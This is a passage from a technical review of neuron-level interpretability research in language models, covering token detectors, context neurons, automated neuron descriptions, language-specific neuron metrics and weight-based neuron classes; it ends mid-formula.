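Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, reached a rather different view of the early layers. They studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons use ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, and the team needed no threshold to identify the active ones.

Many neurons were dead, meaning they never activated on a varied sample of over 20 million tokens. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% were dead. Practically all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the live neurons also activated least often.

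Twenty million tokens is a small sample for finding rare triggers. A neuron that activates on average once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of never activating in that sample and therefore looking dead. Voita and colleagues accept that some of the dead neurons may detect very rare patterns, which would fit their wider argument that early neurons specialise.

For the live neurons in the lower half, they set a strict test. A neuron is a token detector if

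1. five or fewer tokens account for at least 95% of its activations,
2. it activates at least 95% of the time when one of these tokens appears (tokens that fail this condition drop out), and
3. the tokens that remain still account for at least 95% of its activations.

The 66B model had 5,351 token detectors. Most detected variants of one word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms. These neurons are very clean, but they make up only about one in 220 neurons in the lower half of the model, counting dead ones, so we can't infer from them what a typical early neuron does.

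The distribution of token detectors across layers changed with model size. In the smaller models, the number of detectors per layer rose and then fell. Models with 13 billion parameters or more had many from the first layer, and the number then went through three distinct stages. No layer of the 66B model detected more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detected over 10,000, because each layer's detectors responded mostly to tokens that no lower layer had detected. Higher layers therefore contained detectors for tokens that the first layer could have detected.

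Voita and colleagues also compared the detectors' output weights with the vocabulary. The detectors promoted likely next tokens, as Geva and colleagues would have predicted. But the outputs of over 80% of them also pointed away from the token they had detected. These neurons thus help to erase the detected token from the residual stream, presumably because the stream must end up representing the next token rather than the current one.

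The two accounts of the early layers conflict. Gurnee and colleagues argue that phrases share neurons in early layers because there are too many phrases for each to have its own. Voita and colleagues argue that early layers can dedicate neurons to shallow patterns because these are few, and that sharing becomes necessary in higher layers, where concepts outnumber neurons. It is also hard to see why a model would make phrases share neurons while most of a layer's neurons go unused.

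The findings may conflict partly because the teams counted different things. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of single tokens but billions of pairs, so a layer could have dedicated neurons for common tokens and still need to share neurons among phrases. Model size also matters, since the largest OPT model is almost ten times the size of the largest Pythia model in the comparison, and both dead neurons and detectors became more common as OPT models grew. But these differences don't fully explain the conflict, because Voita and colleagues also found neurons specialised in two- and three-token phrases, again more of them in larger models. Deciding between the accounts would require both measurements on the same model.

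### Neurons that track position

Some OPT neurons responded to where a token stood in the text, whatever the token was. To find them, Voita and colleagues computed the mutual information between a neuron's activity and position. If f is the neuron's overall firing rate and fₚ its rate at position p, then over T positions

I = (1/T) Σₚ [ fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f)) ]

This measure is zero if the neuron fires at the same rate at every position, and it rises as position better predicts whether the neuron is active. The team kept neurons with values above 0.05.

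The clearest position-sensitive neurons were active within certain ranges of positions and inactive everywhere else. In the second layer of the 125M OPT model, the ranges of ten neurons together covered every position in the text, and all ten were needed to cover them. Small models relied on such neurons more than large ones did. OPT adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so information about position is available from the first layer.

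An annotator who reads the passages that most activate a positional neuron will find nothing in common among them and will probably call the neuron uninterpretable. A layer with many such neurons would look less structured than it is.

### Context neurons in the middle layers

A property such as "this text is in French" holds for hundreds of tokens, while a phrase lasts only a few. Gurnee and colleagues expected such context features to get their own neurons because they matter for predicting almost every token in the passage, so interference would worsen many predictions. Context features can also occur together, as in a French text about law, so in superposition they would interfere with each other more than phrases do.

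The probes found single neurons for contexts such as French, the programming language Go and US patent documents, mostly in the middle layers. The Go neuron was in layer 6 of Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers. Many programming languages use the word "return", but this neuron activated on it only in Go code. This suggests that one use of context neurons is to distinguish identical tokens that are likely to be followed by different text.

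To test whether the model used these neurons, the team set a neuron's activation to zero on all tokens and measured the change in the model's loss. In the 70M model, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected the loss on other languages. In the 6.9B model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. That effect is 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons, so a single neuron's importance fell roughly in line with its share of the network. This compares just one neuron in each model, and the near match may be a coincidence. But it shows that a label can fit equally well in two models even when the labelled neuron matters far less in one of them.

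Even these neurons did not match their labels exactly. The French neuron also activated on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stopped activating inside code comments. Gurnee and colleagues wrote that the neurons seemed monosemantic, but that proving it would require searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

### Context in the first layer

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) identifies neurons that track context in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The method starts from the weights and needs only one sample text.

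An attention head takes a weighted average over the preceding tokens. The weight on token xᵢ is a product of two factors, one for its position and one for its content, divided by the sum of these products over all tokens. That sum normally makes attention hard to analyse, because every token's weight depends on all the others. But six heads in the first layer spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content, so differences between tokens average out and the sum hardly changes from one ordinary text to another. Gibson therefore measured the sum once, on a "calibration text", and treated it as a constant.

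The combined input from these heads to neuron j then reduces to a weighted tally:

context input to neuron j ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ cⱼ(xᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the weight of position i, and cⱼ(x) is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. Each token in the surrounding text in effect counts for or against the neuron activating, and sorting the vocabulary by cⱼ shows which tokens do which. For neuron 704, the most positive values belong to tokens such as "favour", "colour", "Labour", "BBC" and "Melbourne", and the most negative to "favor", "color", "center", "Texas" and "baseball". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It was not active on the calibration text, so this label can't be an accident of that sample.

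Gibson found hundreds of such neurons, including ones for astronomy, religious writing and code. On 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the tally and the heads' true contribution was 0.95. The approximation was worse for texts, such as the Bible, with an unusual share of very common words. Gibson also fixed the current token as "the" and its position as halfway through the model's maximum text length. The results therefore describe what the surrounding text contributes to a neuron, which is only part of its input, and give little evidence of how the neuron behaves on other tokens.

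This contradicts the strong claim that context features belong to the middle layers, though some of the disagreement comes from architecture. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so its first-layer MLP neurons receive information only about the current token and cannot respond to context, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. A comparison with GPT-2's first layer would therefore show a large difference in context neurons that does not come from what either model learned.

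Gibson's result shows that context neurons can appear in the first layer. A tally of words is enough to recognise a dialect or a topic, and one round of attention can compute that tally. The result doesn't show that context neurons are as common or as precise there as in the middle layers, because Gibson analysed only the first layer in detail and the probes still found their most accurate context neurons further up.

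### Scoring explanations for every neuron

Probes and token tests cover the features that someone thought of. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to cover everything by having GPT-4 describe each neuron in GPT-2 XL. Their score for a description works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads passages in which the neuron was most active, with each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation.
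2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and a set of passages, and predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The second step uses five passages from among those that activate the neuron most strongly and five random ones. The average score was 0.151, and only about 1,700 of roughly 300,000 neurons scored 0.8 or higher.

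A low score has at least two possible causes: the neuron may have no simple description, or the explainer may have missed one that exists. So late neurons aren't necessarily less interpretable, as people have inferred from the fall in scores often said to occur towards the later layers of GPT-2 XL. The risk of missing a description is particularly relevant in those layers. *Softmax Linear Units* suggests that late neurons prepare the next token. If so, the passages that activate a late neuron may have in common what comes next, and a description of the passages themselves will miss it.

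*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024) suggests that a neuron can score poorly because the explainer missed its pattern. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating positive and negative activations separately because the neurons are gated. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron and sign, and kept the one with the highest score. For one neuron in the last layer, four of five sampled descriptions, such as "official documentation", scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, word fragments containing "ab" as in "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. An explainer with a single attempt would most likely have failed to explain this neuron.

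The average score also changed differently with depth, falling from layer 1 to layer 11, about a third of the way up, and then rising again. In layers 14–18 and 30–31, the scores formed two clusters, one for neurons that were easy to describe and one for neurons that weren't, so the average represents neither cluster. A steady decline with depth is therefore not a general property of language models, though GPT-2 XL and Llama differ in too many ways to tell which difference is responsible.

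Choi and colleagues got the same dip with three explainers. One was GPT-4o-mini, another was a fine-tuned version of it, and the third was a Llama model trained on the second one's output, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models would be. The level of the scores depends heavily on the simulator, the model that predicts activations from a description. On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 with a simulator fine-tuned for the task, but 0.38 with a larger model that had only been given instructions. Scores for a human expert's descriptions fell similarly, from 0.55 to 0.34. Scores from different projects therefore aren't directly comparable, and it is safer to compare how they change across layers.

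### What a high score is worth

Using scores to compare how much structure different layers have also assumes that higher scores mean more structure. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they checked how closely the sentences that fitted the explanation matched the sentences that activated the neuron.

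On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the inputs that fitted its explanation, and 50% of the inputs that activated it fitted the explanation. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, a higher GPT-4 score didn't go with better agreement (the correlation was −0.1), but the scores were all high and close together, which makes any correlation hard to see. Random pairings of neurons and explanations had no agreement, so the explanations did capture something about their neurons. Huang and colleagues also swapped activations between inputs to test whether the model used the neurons as the explanations implied, and found little or no evidence that it did.

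They show with a small example how a wrong explanation can score perfectly. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is false, but the score suffers only if "2001" turns up in the test passages. It won't be in the neuron's strongest passages except by chance, so it has to be in one of the five random ones. If a fraction n of all passages contain "2001", the probability of that is

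1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

With n at 0.1%, the mistake would go unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

Testing descriptions mainly on a neuron's strongest activations could also make early layers look more interpretable than they are. When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for the strongest activations of the polysemantic "prime factors" neuron in Pythia's layer 1, 16 of the top 20 were responses to the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Choi and colleagues scored their descriptions on a similar sample, the 20 strongest passages and five random ones. A description like "German words beginning with Schönhe" could score very well there while missing nearly everything the neuron responds to. If such neurons are most common in early layers, as the probing results suggest, the high scores in Llama's early layers may partly reflect neurons that respond to many things but whose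 strongest activations share one trigger. The dip at layer 11 would then reflect a decline in such neurons as much as a loss of structure, but the top 20 passages can't show whether this is the case.

More recently, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) presented *DUNE*, a method that splits a unit into several subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original. As a baseline, they scored the unsplit units in layers 13 and 16 of Gemma 3 270M and layer 21 of Qwen3 0.6B, all in the last third of their models. In one test, a language model acting as judge saw four passages that activated a unit and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded between 20.3% and 21.6% of the time for the unsplit units, compared with 20% for guessing, so it could detect almost nothing that the activating passages had in common.

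The units in this result are coordinates of the MLP's output, not neurons inside it, so there is much less reason to expect each to have a meaning of its own. The result therefore isn't evidence that late neurons are meaningless. It also covers only three layers in two small models, which is too few to show how interpretable structure varies with depth.

The results are more useful for showing that scores depend on the cut-off for counting a unit as active. In a test of whether descriptions predict activity on new text, DUNE's subunits in Gemma's layer 16 scored 75.9 when anything above 1% of a subunit's maximum counted as active, and 85.5 when the cut-off was 25%. If weak activations are more common in some layers than in others, a fixed cut-off will favour the layers where they are rare. A unit can also score highly with a poor description. An unsplit unit in the same layer scored 0.93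 out of 1 with the description "mathematical limits and infinity", yet the passages that activated it included one about a restaurant selling chicken and waffles.

### Reading depth from labels

The number of labelled neurons in a layer depends on the list of labels, so it doesn't measure how much nameable structure the layer contains. Gurnee and colleagues probed for languages, code and document sources, so they could find neurons for those. Including more phrases in the list would have raised the early layers' share of labelled neurons, and including more contexts would have raised the middle layers' share.

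The list can also be too coarse. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and words capitalized for emphasis online. A probe for capital letters would then find no single neuron that matches well in the larger model, even though each of the finer neurons is easy to interpret. If models make finer distinctions in some layers than in others, those layers will seem to have fewer interpretable neurons.

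A feature that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. The team found neurons that each activated on the names of athletes from one sport. Each neuron is simple to describe, but a probe for "athlete" needs all of them. Checking which neurons activate together can identify this case, because only one of them should be active for any one athlete. The same check can't distinguish superposition from a feature that combines several others, such as "living female footballer", because the neurons for each part are active together. Probes on a single layer also miss features that a model assembles over several layers, which limits their use for studying depth.

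The choice of comparison text matters as much as the choice of label. One neuron identified titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 when the comparison text was a random sample of other tokens. In raw counts, however, paper titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score. A fair test would have included headings as near misses. Which near misses to include depends on the layer. An early neuron should be tested against other phrases that share a word, and a context neuron against related languages or document types.

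Labels are therefore much better evidence that something exists at a given depth than that it doesn't. Gibson needed only the first layer of one model to show that context neurons can occur early. Showing that a layer lacks interpretable neurons would require descriptions that cover the full range of activations, near misses suited to that layer, and some way to recognise neurons whose triggers share no words, such as the positional ones.

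## Neurons tied to one language

Language is a convenient feature for testing whether a depth profile depends on the measure used to produce it. Text is already sorted by language, and several groups have looked for language-specific neurons in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. They describe their results quite differently, and since the model hardly varies, most of the difference should come from their methods.

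### Scoring a neuron by language

Most of this work uses a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced. For each neuron, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on text in each language and record the share of tokens on which the neuron fires. A gated neuron counts as firing if its gate reading is positive, whatever its second reading.
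2. Divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Call the results qₖ, one for each language k.
3. Compute the entropy, LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ.

The entropy is 0 if the neuron fires in only one language. With three languages, its maximum is ln 3, or 1.10, for a neuron that fires equally often in all of them. Here are four invented neurons:

| Neuron | English | French | Chinese | LAPE |
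|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 60% | 3% | 0.37 |
| B | 0.03% | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.37 |
| C | 3% | 60% | 60% | 0.79 |
| D | 60% | 90% | 60% | 1.08 |

A and B have the same score, although B hardly ever fires, because entropy depends only on proportions. Tang and colleagues therefore added a second condition. Besides being among the 1% with the lowest entropy, a neuron must have a firing rate in at least one language that exceeds the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applied LAPE to programming languages, found that this cut-off was 0.554 for Llama-3.1-8B.

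To count as language-specific under LAPE, a neuron has to fire on more than half of the tokens in some language. A neuron that detects a single French word is highly specific to French, but it fires on far too few tokens to qualify. If early layers contain many word detectors, as the evidence from OPT suggests, LAPE will miss them.

The score also depends on which languages are compared. Without Chinese, neurons A and C both score 0.19, and C looks like a purely French neuron.

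### One profile, two descriptions

Tang and colleagues described the distribution of language-specific neurons across the 80 layers of LLaMA-2 70B as a skewed U. The second layer had about 7,000 of these neurons, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had over 1,000 each.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B with 21 languages and found most language-specific neurons in layers 17–28, with the highest counts at 27 and 28. They found no such early concentration, as layers 0–15 had few of these neurons apart from small peaks around layers 3–4 and 8–9. They suggested that newer models differ from older ones in architecture or training data.

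Then *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reported a U shape in Llama-3.1-8B after all, both for LAPE and for a new clustering-based method, DLN. It also gave counts for every layer, which add up as follows (the DLN columns cover neurons that the method assigned to a single language):

| Layers | LAPE | LAPE per layer | DLN | DLN per layer | In both |
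|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 146 | 37 | 129 | 32 | 38 |
| 4–16 | 349 | 27 | 119 | 9 | 36 |
| 17–28 | 3,161 | 263 | 1,605 | 134 | 694 |
| 29–31 | 931 | 310 | 1,119 | 373 | 221 |
| All | 4,587 | 143 | 2,972 | 93 | 989 |

These counts fit the description in *Language Arithmetics* much better than a U. The LAPE neurons have small early peaks at layer 3 (90 neurons) and layer 9 (36), and a maximum at layer 28 (691), almost exactly where Gurgurov and colleagues found them. An even spread would put 143 neurons in each layer, and no layer before 17 has that many. The first four layers have slightly more than the next thirteen, so the curve technically has a left arm, but it is about an eighth as high as the right one.

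The two projects therefore differ mainly in what they call the curve. Both studied the base model, so instruction tuning can't explain the different descriptions, and both used the 1% and 95th-percentile rules. One covered 21 languages, with up to 500 MB of text per language, mostly from the web. The other covered seven, with 100,000 tokens per language from Wikipedia. Neither the choice of languages nor the text changed the curve's overall shape much.

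The choice of languages affected which neurons LAPE selected. With seven languages, it assigned 822 neurons to French and 715 to Chinese. With 21, it assigned 269 to French but still 681 to Chinese. More languages shared the 1% of neurons that LAPE selects, and the larger set included Italian and Portuguese, which are closely related to French. Adding them raises the entropy of a neuron that fires on all three, so LAPE is less likely to select it.

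*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the language of a model's output, also places language-specific structure mainly in the later layers of the instruction-tuned version of the model, roughly layers 16 to 32. This is only indirect support, because most of its methods change the residual stream rather than single neurons.

### Similar curves from different neurons

DLN uses the values of a neuron's gate activations, not just their sign. It builds a histogram of these values for each language and measures the overlap between each pair of histograms as the fraction of area they share, from 0 to 1. It then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If that overlap is at most 0.40 (the cut-off for this model), DLN labels the neuron as specific to the languages in the smaller group.

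DLN finds neurons that LAPE cannot, such as one whose gate value is positive in every language but much larger in French, or one whose gate value is negative in every language but distinctly different in English. DLN found 188 English neurons, compared with 61 for LAPE. Of the 188, 70% had a negative average activation on English text.

The two methods selected 989 neurons in common, which is 22% of LAPE's selection and a third of DLN's. Random selections of the same sizes would share about 30, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. The overlap is especially small in layers 0–2, where LAPE selected 56 neurons and DLN 38, with only four in common. Two methods can therefore give similar depth profiles while selecting mostly different neurons.

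To compare the selections, the team replaced each neuron's activation with its average in the other languages and measured the increase in loss. Replacing the neurons that only LAPE had selected raised the loss by 0.10 on their own language and 0.02 on the others. For neurons that only DLN had selected, the increases were 0.30 and 0.004. This test favours DLN, because the replacement shifts a neuron's activation by roughly the gap that DLN uses to select it. However, shifting random neurons by the same amount had only about 1% of the effect. When the team set activations to zero instead, DLN's neurons still had the larger effect on loss in most languages, but LAPE's had the larger effect in Chinese and Japanese.

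If DLN is the better measure, language-specific neurons are even more concentrated in the last layers than they appear under LAPE. The last three layers contain 38% of the single-language neurons found by DLN, compared with 20% of those found by LAPE.

Including neurons shared between languages moves the profile even later. DLN found only 27 neurons for Chinese alone, but 376 for Chinese together with other languages, most often Japanese. Nearly half of its 654 multi-language neurons are in the last three layers, and 166 are in the last layer.

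In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), Mondal, Sen and colleagues compared LAPE with another method, which counts how often a neuron exceeds the 90th percentile of its activations. The two methods selected largely different neurons, possibly because of a flaw in the second method. As written, its formula takes the percentile from the same neuron in the same language, so every neuron would score about 10% and the ranking would be noise. They may have computed it differently in practice.

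LAPE's own profile may also partly reflect how often neurons fire in each layer. The average share of tokens on which a gate is positive is itself U-shaped in Llama-3.1-8B, falling from 38% in layer 0 to 16% in layer 17 and rising to 48% in layer 31. LAPE applies one firing-rate cut-off to the whole model, so neurons in layers with higher firing rates qualify more easily. Firing rates can't fully explain the profile, because layers 0–2 have some of the highest rates but almost no LAPE neurons, and the last layer has the highest rate but only a quarter as many LAPE neurons as layer 28. A separate cut-off for each layer would show how much of the profile comes from firing rates.

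### A classification with the opposite result

A much larger disagreement comes from Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*. They ran 100 passages, each in 12 languages, through the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They sorted the neurons by average activation in each language into four categories: dead (active in no language), language-specific (active in one), partially shared (active in some) and shared by all.

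Partially shared neurons were common in the early layers, less common in the middle and common again near the end. This resembles the U shape, but for neurons active in several languages. Neurons shared by all languages and dead neurons both increased in the middle layers. By contrast, Pokharel and colleagues describe language-specific neurons in Llama as denser in layers 0–6 and relatively few in layers 24–29. LAPE gives nearly the reverse, with its peak in layers 24–29.

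Instruction tuning could contribute to the difference, but the definitions alone are enough to produce it. In this scheme, a neuron that is active in both Spanish and French is partially shared, even if it is inactive in the other ten languages. Under LAPE, the same neuron would have low entropy and could be selected for both. Conversely, a neuron whose average is just above the cut-off in Hindi and just below it in every other language would be language-specific here, but LAPE would reject it because its firing rate is about the same in every language. A sample of 100 passages also leaves some uncertainty about which side of the cut-off such a neuron belongs on.

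"Dead" also has a looser meaning here than in the OPT work. A neuron with a low average activation can still fire often, so the rise in dead neurons in Llama's middle layers doesn't conflict with the dead neurons in OPT's first half.

Pokharel and colleagues caution that the layer patterns are descriptive, and that the categories need not be sharply separated or have a single function. They used the categories to choose which layers to steer. A coarse summary may be enough for that, but it is weak evidence about where language-specific neurons are.

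### Script and the two ends of the network

A neuron that passes every test for French or Hindi may respond to the script rather than the language itself. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used LAPE to select neurons before and after altering the text. When they rewrote languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Hindi, in the Latin alphabet, keeping the words and their order, LAPE selected mostly different neurons. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3 in Llama-3.2-1B. The romanised text didn't activate the English neurons either. Shuffling the words within sentences, which destroys grammar but keeps the script, had much less effect, and the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. The larger Llama-3-8B behaved similarly.

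Many of these neurons therefore seem to track the written form of the text, which fits Tang and colleagues' explanation for the U shape. They proposed that the first layers convert different languages into a shared representation, and the last layers convert it back into the words of one language. In LLaMA-2 70B, they found that the internal vectors for translations of the same text became more similar in the early layers and less similar again towards the end, the reverse of the pattern in the neuron counts.

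Gurgurov and colleagues add evidence for the second conversion. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to the residual stream after each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, words in the target language mostly appeared in layers 25–30, close to the peak in language-specific neurons. This is a correlation across layers, but it fits the idea that the late neurons help to choose words in the right language.

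The first conversion is harder to see in the counts, because only some models have a concentration of language-specific neurons in their early layers. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers, like Llama-3.1-8B, and Tang and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia text in the same seven languages. Its first layer holds 23% of its language-specific neurons, counting a neuron once for each of its languages, compared with under 1% in Llama-3.1-8B. SmolLM3-3B also has a clear concentration in an early layer, with 243 LAPE neurons in layer 4, more than twice its average per layer. BLOOM 7B, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, has no early concentration. Counted in the same way as for LLaMA-2, the first 15 of its 30 layers have a total of 27 language-specific neurons, and the last layer has 1,837.

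The share of English in the training data can't explain this pattern alone. LLaMA-2, which has the early arm, was trained on about 90% English, and BLOOM, which lacks it, on 34%. But Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 95% English and has hardly any early arm either. Tokenisation is another possible explanation, since Llama 3.1 has a much larger vocabulary than LLaMA-2 and so splits non-English words into fewer pieces for the early layers to join. Testing this would require models that differ only in their vocabulary.

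The concentration in late layers is the more consistent result, but it doesn't show how interpretable structure in general is distributed across depth. LAPE always selects 1% of the neurons, however many good language neurons the model has, so its counts only show how that 1% is distributed across layers. The other 99% may respond to phrases, topics or grammar at any depth. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the automatic descriptions discussed earlier scored better in the first few layers than at layer 11, although LAPE finds few neurons at either depth in the base model.

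## What the weights show without running the model

All the methods discussed so far need text, and they can miss a neuron if its trigger is rare in that text. Weights are available for every neuron, and comparing them is fast. Gerstner and Schütze needed less than a minute per model to compare weights, but about 25 hours to record which texts most strongly activated each neuron in OLMo-7B. However, the results of a weight comparison are difficult to interpret.

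### Adding to a direction or removing it

The cosine between a plain neuron's input weights r and its output weights o shows what the neuron does to the direction it reads. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and the reading is 2, so a ReLU neuron has an activation of 2. If the cosine is 0.5, the neuron adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to its own reading, which rises to 3. Gerstner and Schütze call this effect enrichment. If the cosine is −0.5, the reading falls to 1, which they call depletion. If the cosine is 0, the reading stays at 2 because the neuron writes in a direction it doesn't read.

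Two random directions in a stream of d dimensions have a cosine of around 1/√d in size, or 0.018 for the 3,072 dimensions of Llama-3.2-3B. Trained weights aren't spread evenly over all directions, though, so a better baseline keeps the trained vectors and shuffles which output goes with which input. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) did this for models trained for the study, using a measure of how symmetrically the MLP responds to small changes in its input. The real pairing scored higher than all 999 shuffled ones in every training run, for both plain and gated neurons, so training does determine which output goes with which input.

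### Six classes of gated neuron

A gated neuron also has gate weights g, so there are three cosines to consider. Because the signs of r and o are arbitrary as a pair, only the size of cos(g, o) matters. Gerstner and Schütze count a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size is above 0.5, which gives six classes. The last two columns add up their counts for OLMo-7B:

| Class | cos(r, o) | Size of cos(g, o) | Neurons | Share |
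|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | 192,377 | 54.6% |

In the conditional classes, the gate reads a different direction from the one the neuron changes. For example, if r and o both stand for the word "review" and g stands for "a verb comes next", the neuron strengthens "review" only if a verb is likely. In a proportional change neuron, g and o share a direction, and the reading along r determines how much of that direction the neuron adds or subtracts. An orthogonal output neuron writes mostly to directions that it doesn't read.

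"Conditional" can be misleading, because the gate weights g and the input weights r may detect the same concept. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If g and r were both (1, 0), the neuron's activation would be positive over half the plane. With g = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), it would be positive over only a quarter, making the neuron a more precise detector of (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and suggest it as a reason why g and r are nearly perpendicular in most neurons.

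### One neuron in detail

The classes describe what a neuron should do, but its actual behavior can differ. The output weights of neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B point towards the token "again", while both r and g point away from it. With cos(r, o) = −0.85 and cos(g, o) = −0.72, it is a depletion neuron.

Suppose the stream points away from "again", with a gate reading G of 1 and an input reading R of 3. Swish(1) is 0.73, and multiplying it by R gives an activation of 2.2. The neuron adds "again" and cancels part of what it read, as a depletion neuron should. If "again" is instead a likely next token, with G = −1 and R = −3, Swish(−1) is −0.27 and the activation is +0.81. The neuron still adds "again", but this strengthens the direction the stream already had.

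*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) tested 20 million tokens and found that G was positive and R negative on 67.7% of them, even though the similarity of g and r (their cosine is 0.72) suggests that G and R would usually have the same sign. On those tokens, the neuron subtracted "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

Both readings were negative on 17% of tokens. On these tokens, the neuron's strongest activations often occurred where "again" was a plausible next token, such as after "once". They never exceeded 1.58, whereas activations on other tokens ranged from −5.12 to 3.48. Looking only at the neuron's strongest activations overall would therefore have missed the pattern that best fits its weights.

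### Enrichment early, depletion late

Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosines for 12 gated models from six families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In all 12, the median of cos(r, o) was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end.

They treat Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, as representative. A quarter of its neurons write to a direction they read, meaning they belong to any class except orthogonal output. The share reaches 50% in layers 7–11, a quarter to two fifths of the way up. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The few such neurons in late layers are often depletion or proportional change neurons. The overall share varies between models, though the order doesn't. In OLMo-7B, 45% of neurons write to a direction they read, as the table above shows.

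The 50% figure depends heavily on the cut-off. If the cosines in a layer followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, raising their average from 0.35 to 0.5 would raise the share above 0.5 from 16% to 50%. Gerstner and Schütze's plots of individual neurons suggest a similar shift. Many of the orthogonal output neurons belong to the same large cluster as the enrichment neurons, and this cluster sits above zero in most layers and moves below it near the end. The median's change of sign is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

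A cosine of 0.5 is also a modest similarity, since only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the direction the neuron reads. Cosines close to 1 are very rare, so even a clear enrichment neuron mostly adds something new. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that it adds related information, such as "Dublin" when it reads "Ireland".

The profile changes mostly gradually across layers, with exceptions at both ends. The first layer differs a lot from model to model, and a separate cluster of depletion neurons appears in the last few layers (25–27 in Llama-3.2-3B). Gerstner and Schütze hadn't yet tested by ablation whether early enrichment and late depletion belong to separate stages of inference. The title of a follow-up, *Weakening neurons* (Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2026), attributes "outsize influence" to weakening neurons. According to Oh and colleagues, the paper classifies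 gated neurons as strengthening or weakening by comparing their weights with mismatched pairs.

### The opposite order in plain models

Older models with plain neurons seem to have the opposite order. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) computed the same cosine for GPT-2, and Gerstner and Schütze interpreted the results as showing that depletion neurons are mostly in earlier layers. Voita and colleagues found early token detectors in OPT, most of which help to erase the token they detect, and believed that these were the first known mechanism for removing information from the stream. These detectors seem to fit the same order, but Voita and colleagues identified them by their activations, so they don't necessarily have negative cosines. They are also a tiny share of OPT's early neurons.

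Oh and colleagues trained plain models with 4 to 12 layers, which provide better evidence. Almost no neurons in the early layers had a positive cosine, except for some in the first layer of the 12-layer model, but between a quarter and a half of the neurons in the second half of the layers had one.

The pattern in GPT-2 is less clear, and it isn't simply the reverse of the pattern in the gated models. Oh and colleagues found that the share of neurons with a negative cosine in GPT-2 small rises with depth, which is hard to reconcile with Gerstner and Schütze's reading. Both could be right if early layers have fewer negative cosines but more strongly negative ones.

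### Does gating explain the difference?

The sign of a gated neuron's effect depends on its gate as well as on its weights. If the stream changes slightly, the activation changes along the direction

f(G) r + R f′(G) g

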